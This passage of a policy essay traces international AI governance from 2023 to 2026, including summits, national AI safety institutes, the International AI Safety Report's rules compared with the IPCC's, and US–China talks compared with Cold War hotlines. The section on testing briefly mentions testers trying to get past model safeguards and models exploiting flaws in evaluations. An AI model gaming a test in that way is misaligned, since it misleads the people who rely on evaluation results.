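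Critics such as Tegmark and Brakel argue that the summits have lost the purpose for which Britain started them. The two belong to the same campaigning organisation, so their complaints are not independent. But DGA Group, which advises businesses, also found that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi, and some policymakers told Nolan that the summit there felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The summits' titles and the promises companies made at them also suggest a move away from safety. The title changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit and then AI Impact Summit. In Seoul companies promised to say when they would stop developing or deploying a model, and in New Delhi they promised usage statistics and better tests in neglected languages.

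The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, describes the same change more favourably, as a steady broadening from existential risk to AI's real-world effects. The case for broadening the agenda is that most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. Their governments worry about jobs, about languages that the models handle badly and about depending on suppliers in two countries that control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told delegates in New Delhi that every hospital and government using AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". These countries would have little reason to attend a summit devoted to catastrophic risk, and any global rules on safety would eventually need their consent. The number of supporters tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi.

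The argument is reasonable for the smaller countries but explains the two largest powers less well. Both signed at Bletchley, where the whole subject was safety, so a broader agenda was not needed to bring them in. It was also not enough to keep the United States, which declined to sign the broad text in Paris. The change of American administration in January 2025 probably mattered more than the choice of themes.

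China's record suggests another explanation. It signed the general declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but did not join three more specific agreements: the testing agreement of 2023, the Seoul ministers' statement and the Paris Call. If that pattern holds, a broad agenda keeps governments involved mainly because it commits them to very little. The Paris Call involved greater commitments and began with nine states. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, were not among them, although both had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February.

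## National AI safety institutes and their network, 2023 to 2026

The precedents for the new institutes were mostly national. Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce that ministers had based on the team that bought the country's Covid vaccines, though Sunak named no older institution as a model for the institute in his October 2023 speech. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory that dates from 1901.

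### The Vaccine Taskforce

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it and reported directly to the prime minister. Her team ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

In 2023, UK ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described it as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". At that stage, ministers mainly wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in AI and to use safe, reliable models widely.

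Two of the vaccine team's arrangements reappeared in June 2023, when the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the government promised the taskforce "the same agility and delegated authority" as the vaccine team (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Fast hiring is harder to trace to the vaccine team. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing leading technical staff into government for less than companies pay, which shows that recruitment went well but not that it followed the vaccine team's example.

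Bingham's vaccine team could bargain with manufacturers by offering large orders, but Hogarth had nothing comparable to offer OpenAI or Anthropic and depended on their goodwill. The vaccine team also worked alongside a medicines regulator, which decided whether anyone could use its vaccines. No British regulator had that power over AI models, and Sunak did not want to rush to create one.

The taskforce's purpose soon changed. In September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from national security. In its first progress report, the taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop tests for dangerous abilities, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in October when he announced the institute.

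The new institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the science department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capability. The institute was therefore the existing taskforce without most of its original purpose.

The AI Security Institute's direct line to the prime minister seems to have lasted. On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

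### The American standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the country's units of measurement and helps industry write technical standards, but has almost no power to enforce them. In January 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and that November the Biden administration chose it to house the American AI Safety Institute.

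The US AI Safety Institute was housed at NIST and inherited its reliance on voluntary cooperation. Under Biden, companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit, as reproduced by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, was to measure and improve the security of AI systems, help industry write "voluntary standards" and reach "voluntary agreements" with developers.

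By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states the center's remit in almost the same sentences, with "SI" in place of "AI". Two administrations with very different views of AI policy kept the arrangement voluntary.

NIST has also continued to build measurement tools. In July 2026 it unveiled a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data is useful because developers cannot train a model on answers they have not seen.

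The US center for AI safety would have worked differently under another agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares NIST with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets compulsory safety standards. NIST takes measurements but leaves compulsory rules to others, and no federal agency had taken on the job of setting such rules for advanced AI models.

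### Japan, Singapore and the British example

In February 2024, Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body that works on computer security and skills. The institute has concentrated on guidance, including on how to evaluate and red-team AI. Three months later, Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that had opened in 2022. Using existing organisations allowed both governments to start quickly, without a new law.

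An entry in the OECD's policy database probably overstates Britain's influence when it describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The American government announced its institute on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech, when there was no working British institute to study. Japan and Singapore may well have taken the idea and the title from Britain, but they chose host organisations based on the institutions they already had.

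British influence is better documented in the software. The British institute wrote Inspect, an open-source program for running tests on AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. Institutes that use Inspect can repeat each other's tests, even if one is in a ministry and another is in a university.

### What happens to a model

A test usually begins with an agreement between an institute and a developer. The developer gives the testers access to a model, often before release, and the two sides settle what information must stay confidential. An institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This is how the American centre was able to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

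The testers then give the model tasks related to serious risks. They may ask it to break into a simulated computer network, or check whether it can help with work relevant to biological or chemical weapons. They also try to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse. Software such as Inspect runs the tasks and records the results, and specialists interpret the scores.

The developer normally hears about problems first, so that it can fix them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models. Some results then become public. In spring 2026 the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

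IAEA inspectors have a legal right of entry under agreements that the inspected state has accepted, but the British institute has no such right. In *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) stressed that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. When companies do cooperate, the institute can see unreleased products, which many regulators cannot do.

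AI evaluations also differ from nuclear inspections in what they can measure. A nuclear inspector can compare a declared quantity of uranium with the quantity on site, but a model comes with no such declaration, and abilities have no common unit. Success on a test shows that the model can do a task under the test conditions, while failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right instructions or tools. Models can also exploit flaws in a test, and the American centre has published research on such cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

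The IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council for breaching its legal duties. When the British institute finds a problem, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but a developer that ignores it may not have breached any legal duty. No one has a statutory power to stop the release, and the Commons committee listed this among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It also warned that voluntary cooperation does not ensure action when a company's safety assessment differs from a public body's.

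### Access, money and new names

The voluntary system came under strain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month.

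Access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Although Britain had staff, tests and willing companies, the decision still lay with the companies' home government, which could interrupt the work with a request.

In August the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not release the text, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

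The American centre had a small budget, which the Associated Press put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

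Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while supporters thought it could bring the centre more attention and money. Britain had openly chosen a direct line to the head of government from the start. Unlike an informal request, a formal reporting line lets outsiders see who is responsible. The centre also has no law of its own to protect its role. In June a House committee advanced a bill to provide one and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

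Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The OECD's database describes the change as a broader mandate, covering AI-enabled cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI. The mandate also narrowed in one respect, as the government said at the renaming that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had promised tests for social harms such as bias.

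The American change went further. Carvao (2025) described it as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and found the commerce secretary's statement somewhat contradictory because it promised both national security standards and freedom from limits for innovators. The centre's remit now includes defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it unlikely to found an international inspectorate.

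### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the institutes agreed to work together, and they launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November. The founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as "technical organisations" that suggest solutions to AI risks and help governments understand them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), written shortly before the launch, called the network arguably the main concrete effort at international coordination on AI safety.

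British, American and Singaporean specialists led the network's first joint test, a trial run conducted for its launch. Several institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, answering accurately from a supplied text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments could disagree about a model's abilities only because they had set up the test differently.

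Singapore led a second exercise in 2025, in which institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers varied in the same way, so people still had to check the grading.

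A third exercise tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored. That was sensible for a new kind of testing, but the exercises therefore provide better evidence about evaluation methods than about which models are dangerous.

Testing open-weight models also let the institutes avoid a confidentiality problem, since a company that gives the British institute access to an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to nine other governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) weighed the opportunities and risks of passing information to the network and offered only a tentative proposal. Members without their own access agreements therefore depend on what institutes with such agreements can share.

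In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and published a document on best practice in evaluation, as the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

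The network's new name suits its work, which resembles that of national measurement laboratories. Those laboratories have cooperated to keep their units consistent since the Metre Convention of 1875, and they now regularly measure the same object and compare results. In the joint tests, the AI institutes do the same with an AI model. NIST takes part in both efforts, so influence is plausible, but this evidence establishes only a resemblance. Comparing results is also much harder for the AI institutes, because they lack agreed definitions like the one laboratories have for the kilogram.

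Networks of regulators are a weaker comparison for the network of AI safety institutes. Banking supervisors who agree on a standard can each impose it on banks in their own jurisdiction, but most of the AI network's members lack such powers over developers. The European Commission is the clear exception among the founders, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Those powers come from European law, so other members do not gain them by joining the network.

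The institutes could also contribute their methods to formal standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) set out three ways for them to cooperate with standards organisations, and counted their existing international links as an advantage. A testing method that became a standard could be written into contracts and laws, even though the institute that developed it had no power to enforce it.

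### A first step towards inspection, or a substitute

One argument for seeing the institutes as a first step is that an inspectorate would need skilled staff, working tests and some experience of dealing with developers anyway. Britain acquired all of these before Parliament had agreed on a law. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a commentary critical of the plan. The following month the Commons committee recommended filling all ten gaps it had found, including the lack of statutory access to models.

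The opposite view is that voluntary testing lets governments put off harder decisions. Sunak offered the institute as an alternative to early regulation, and three years later it still had no legal right of access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by testers they choose. That claim leaves out the government institutes, although developers can also choose whether to give them access.

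By late 2026 the two leading institutes supported different sides of this argument. Britain's experience had given ministers and MPs a reason to seek inspection powers. In the United States, successive administrations had kept testing voluntary, and in September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how his government would check it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a third course for Britain. The institute would research ways to verify what developers are doing and help private testing firms develop. The national accreditation service would certify firms that met its requirements. Accredited firms could examine many more systems than one government institute can. But they would still need access, and a firm that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

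A British law would also have limited reach because, as the Commons committee acknowledged, companies in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make inspection a condition of selling in its market, but a developer might prefer to leave, and its home government might tell it not to cooperate. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, to coincide with Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants a G20 agreement that year too.

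## The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's procedures

Britain's AI Security Institute also provides most of the staff for the International AI Safety Report, the expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio leads. Bengio makes the final decisions on its text, whereas government delegates make them for the IPCC's summary. Governments took that power in the 1980s, after a small group of independent experts had failed to influence them.

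### Why the IPCC is intergovernmental

In 1985 climate scientists met at Villach in Austria and agreed that the world's average temperature would rise more in the first half of the 21st century than at any time in human history. They came mostly from rich countries and attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions had convened the meeting. In July 1986 the same three organisations set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two of its six members.

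According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), the group had no money, no specific list of questions to answer and no duty to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, a member of the group and later the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

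Another member found money from a private foundation for two workshops in autumn 1987, but several members were too busy to influence them much. The participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC as an analyst, objects that deciding how much warming society should tolerate was a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make for everyone else.

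By then the American government had already asked for something different. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped governments reach a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. He wrote to the US secretary of state, and American agencies discussed his letter during 1986 without agreeing on a reply. The Department of Energy dismissed the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but first wanted governments to help settle the disputed science.

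The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the sceptics more time and the others a process that might eventually lead governments to a treaty. The United States also wanted to stop Tolba from dominating the climate talks as he had dominated those on ozone. The WMO's executive council took up the American idea in mid-1987, and the IPCC first met in November 1988.

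Skodvin's *Origin and Design* concludes that the United States probably wanted more control, especially over any discussion of cutting emissions, which had no other political forum at the time. The United States obtained the chair of the working group on responses to climate change and reportedly used it to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

Bolin had a better reason for involving governments. In the mid-1980s he told a colleague that many countries, particularly developing ones, did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty, later said that the IPCC had taught many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate. In Agrawala's view, government involvement has also led many people to regard the summaries as political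 bargains, which has at times damaged the summaries' credibility.

The IPCC's designers also borrowed from earlier projects. One early proposal came partly from Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist who drew on his experience with an intergovernmental panel for a global weather experiment in the 1970s. N. Sundararaman, the IPCC's first secretary, had worked on a broad American climate assessment early in that decade and wanted the new panel's scope to be as broad. Skodvin finds no precedent for so much government involvement in a large scientific assessment. This finding is compatible with Döös's account, since the 1970s panel had overseen an experiment, while the IPCC was to assess other people's research.

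### How governments and scientists make an IPCC report

The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) begin with a scoping meeting where invited experts draft a report's outline. The Panel, in which every member government has a seat, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees on its scope, schedule and budget.

Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, but the elected officers of the relevant working group choose from the nominees and can add other experts known for their publications. The officers have to balance regions and scientific views, and each group of authors should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more.

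Outside experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors for each chapter help keep the assessment balanced and complete. For one volume of the 1995 assessment, Agrawala counted 700 expert reviewers from 58 countries in the first round. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

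After a further round of written comments on the summary for policymakers, government delegates meet to approve it line by line. They consult the main authors because the summary must be consistent with the chapters. The chapters go through a lighter step called acceptance, in which delegates agree, without debating the wording, that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. The authors remain responsible for the content.

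The chapters must also be consistent with the summary. Once delegates have accepted the chapters, authors can make substantive changes only to bring them into line with the summary or overview. Wording that governments negotiated can therefore lead scientists to correct their chapters, although the IPCC requires them to list such changes openly. Finally, the full Panel accepts the report. It cannot rewrite the summary, because every government has already had the chance to take part in approving it.

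### The rules of February 2024

The British government published the rules for the AI report on 1 February 2024. Its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, describes them as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The IPCC was therefore a stated model for the rules as well as for the general idea. The table compares the IPCC's procedures with the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

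| Subject | IPCC | AI report | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree it | The chair decides, with advice from a panel of government nominees | Reversed |
| Writers | Governments and observers nominate, elected officers select | The chair appoints | Reversed |
| Review by governments | Each government comments on the second draft | Nominees comment on drafts and meet at least twice | Partly matched |
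| Final wording | Delegates approve each line of the summary | The chair decides | Reversed |
| Main text | Governments accept it as balanced | No such step | Left out |
| Disagreement among scientists | Authors describe differing views that have significant support | The report explains where and why experts disagree | Matched |
| Dissent during review | The Panel notes substantial disagreements, and footnotes in shorter technical papers can record them | Nominees can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix | Similar |
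| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed, others if authors justify them | Not all peer-reviewed, but only "high-quality" ones | Similar, but looser |
| Policy advice | Relevant to policy but neutral | Neutral, with no recommendations | Matched |

The British government kept the IPCC's advice on how to write an assessment but reversed most of its rules on who decides. Many scientific bodies avoid policy advice and report disagreement, so a shared phrase is better evidence of copying than the matching rules are. The British rules require writers to consider "scientific, technical, and socio-economic evidence", and the IPCC uses the same three adjectives in the same order throughout its procedures, for evidence, expertise and points of view. Given the press release, the drafters probably took the phrase from the IPCC's procedures.

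The rules on sources and dissent are less original than they look. The IPCC also lets authors use some material that no journal has reviewed. The AI report relies on such material more heavily because much of the important work on AI appears first as a preprint or a company report, and an assessment confined to journals would be out of date before it was published.

In the press release, Bengio said countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". The rules published the same day let those countries' nominees advise but not decide. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a notice listing the panel's members, says the members will share and promote the findings in their own countries. This is the nearest thing to a commitment in the arrangement, and it applies to the nominees rather than their governments.

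The lack of a public scoping step has drawn criticism. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticizes the first full report for listing risks without considering whether the list is complete or explaining how contributors settled on it. Readers of an IPCC report can at least look up the outline that governments agreed. Under the AI report's rules, the chair decides what to include after taking advice and does not have to give reasons.

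Governments jointly adopted the IPCC's procedures in 1999 and had amended them seven times by 2013, whereas the UK alone wrote the rules for the AI report. Those rules covered only the first report and called for a review and an update before any later one. Planning for the second report began in February 2025, but the update log on the UK government page containing the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one change up to July 2025, a new list of panel members.

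### Fifteen months and forty-seven

Sunak announced the AI report at Bletchley on 2 November 2023. The interim version came out six months later, in May 2024, and the full report came out on 29 January 2025, almost 15 months after the announcement.

The IPCC's most recent full assessment of the physical science of climate change is a fair comparison. Governments agreed its outline in September 2017, and the IPCC published it 47 months later, on 9 August 2021. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the 47 months exclude the scoping work before September 2017. At the same pace, a report that governments requested at Bletchley would appear in October 2027. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives five to seven years as the typical length of a complete IPCC cycle, which includes volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions.

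Even 15 months was too slow to keep up with advances in AI. The AI report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a chair's note to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He admitted that many experts, himself included, had thought one of the results out of reach. He could add the note on his own authority, whereas under the IPCC's rules new material in a summary would have had to go before the delegates.

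Government approval accounts for only a small part of the IPCC's slowness. Delegates spent under two weeks approving the summary of the 2021 report. The two main reviews take about four months in total, and written comments on the summary add more time. Most of the 47 months spent on the report went on choosing hundreds of unpaid authors and on writing and revising a very long text. A yearly AI report could probably fit in an approval session, though the writers would have to finish much earlier.

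The greater danger is to the content. Delegates from Washington and Beijing would have to agree on wording about questions that divide scientists, such as how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. Pouget and colleagues note that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise, and they expect this temptation to be strongest where the evidence is most uncertain. The evidence is uncertain on much of what governments want to know about advanced AI.

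### The editions from 2024 to 2026

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, including the government nominees and senior advisers as well as the writers. The report covered only general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted only a few civil society organisations for lack of time. He promised to consult both before the full report.

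The interim report contains the clearest use of the dissent rule. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, thought its tone was "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that nothing they did could help. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. The chair published both objections under Seoighe's name at the back of the report. In the IPCC, an Irish delegate could have raised the complaint about tone before the summary was final, and might have gotten some sentences changed.

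The number of experts rose to 96 for the full report of January 2025, and the OECD joined the panel, which already had nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. Outside reviewers now included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The report has no separate section for dissent, but the rules also allow dissent in footnotes, so the lack of a section does not prove that all the nominees were satisfied with the report.

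By autumn 2025 Bengio and his lead writers had decided that one report a year was not enough. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced a shorter "Key Update" in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first, on capabilities and risks, appeared on 15 October, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The IPCC also publishes special reports between its main assessments, but these go through the full procedure, including line-by-line approval of their summaries. The 2024 rules did not provide for updates, but the chair had full control of the text and could simply start them.

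The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and the writing team had over 30 members. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems, and dropped the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's new scientific panel would deal with the broader concerns. They also added forecasts and scenarios, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. OpenAI joined the company reviewers, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company among them a year earlier, was no longer listed.

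The United States had left the panel by then, though a lawyer from its Commerce Department was still listed as its nominee in July 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 countries and three international organisations. All the other countries on the 2025 panel remained, including China. Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The rules do not require governments to sign, so the refusal changed the list of backers but could not delay the report.

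The British institute still ran the secretariat, together with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Mila's share of the named staff had grown from two of ten in 2025 to five of fourteen in 2026. Each edition so far has appeared shortly before a summit. If that continues, a third full report would be due before the Geneva summit of June 2027, but no permanent mandate requires one.

### Independence and commitment

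Pouget and colleagues wrote their study after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a shared understanding of AI risks. They said it lacked any account of benefits, wide participation by poorer countries, a way to use companies' confidential data, and a permanent home.

They thought no single institution could be fast, scientifically independent and politically persuasive at once, so they recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, which member governments would help write, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, as the British-led report does, under a host such as the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes. Each possible host had a weakness.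 China is not a full member of the OECD, the Council's funding is uncertain, and the institutes' network was small and included mostly wealthy, friendly countries.

Events have supported the first half of the argument, that independence makes a report faster. Neither the Irish objection in 2024 nor the American departure in 2026 delayed publication, and the chair could respond to o3 within weeks.

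The report's independence from Britain is harder to show than its independence from other governments. Bengio wrote that he made sure the British government agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". But Britain chose him, wrote the rules, employs most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Although there is no sign that it interfered with the findings, the scientists' independence depends on a promise by one government, which could also stop providing the staff.

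The report seems to have done less to commit governments to its findings. In January 2025 France's minister for AI and her British counterpart signed a foreword saying that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the coming Paris summit. France had also nominated a panel member and hosted the summit, but it still left the findings out of the declaration. If a French delegate had spent a week defending each line of the summary, the delegate and the ministry might have found it harder to leave the findings out.

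Line-by-line approval has a poor record of binding later governments, though. American delegates helped approve IPCC summaries for more than thirty years, but in January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time, and President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC. Ripert's testimony suggests that approval helps by teaching the officials who take part, who then use what they learned in negotiations. That benefit may not survive a change of administration, and the AI report lost its American nominee after such a change.

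A report can also persuade governments that had no say in it. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that influenced the UN's work without any formal link to it. The British government commissioned that report too, and its pairing of a prominent chair with official staff looks much like Bengio's arrangement, but no document shows that anyone in 2023 had the Stern Review in mind.

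Events since 2024 have partly followed the recommendation. The UN has its own panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts to coordinate the two efforts, but also warned that too close a connection could let trouble in one affect the other. Because Bengio leads both, a government that distrusts him has a reason to doubt each of them.

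### The advisory group of 1986 as a comparison

The sponsors of the AI report, like those of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, acted within months of an important meeting, relied on respected scientists and did not ask governments to approve the results. The American objection of 1986, that government officials had not prepared the findings, would also apply to Bengio's report. Neither the British rules nor the press release mentions the advisory group, so they give no evidence that the report was modelled on it.

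Unlike the advisory group, Bengio has a paid secretariat, a written mandate and a panel through which some 30 governments see the drafts, and ministers receive each edition before a summit. The AI report's ban on policy recommendations also guards against the mistake participants in the 1987 workshops made by proposing limits on warming.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is a closer match for the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues write that governments supply the committee with data, commission its reports and review the drafts, but do not approve them. They suggest it as a model for an independent AI report if the UN ever hosted one. The General Assembly formally acknowledges the committee's reports in resolutions, an advantage that Bengio's reports lack. But knowledge of radiation changes slowly, and the committee does not address safety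 standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology, so governments have much less reason to dispute its findings.

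## United States–China talks and Cold War confidence-building

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which some observers compared with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline was a confidence-building measure, a step meant to prevent misunderstanding between rivals without limiting weapons. The Americans and Soviets later added agreements on nuclear accidents and on incidents at sea.

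### Three agreements between Washington and Moscow

The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two governments came close to nuclear war and some of their messages took hours to arrive. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had to hand his telegrams to a messenger and hope the man went straight to the telegraph office, as Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

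American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Each government had to maintain a terminal on its own territory and deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly. Neither promised to send messages or answer them. The link carried typed text rather than speech, which reduced the danger of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the scene. President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Soviet troops stayed. These cases suggest that a hotline can explain an ambiguous movement but cannot change what a government has decided to do. Ruhl accepts that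 the hotline's overall value is hard to judge, because governments classify most crisis messages and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without it.

No single crisis prompted the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It came out of arms talks that had opened in 1969, after American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other of

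- any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war;
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk;
- planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

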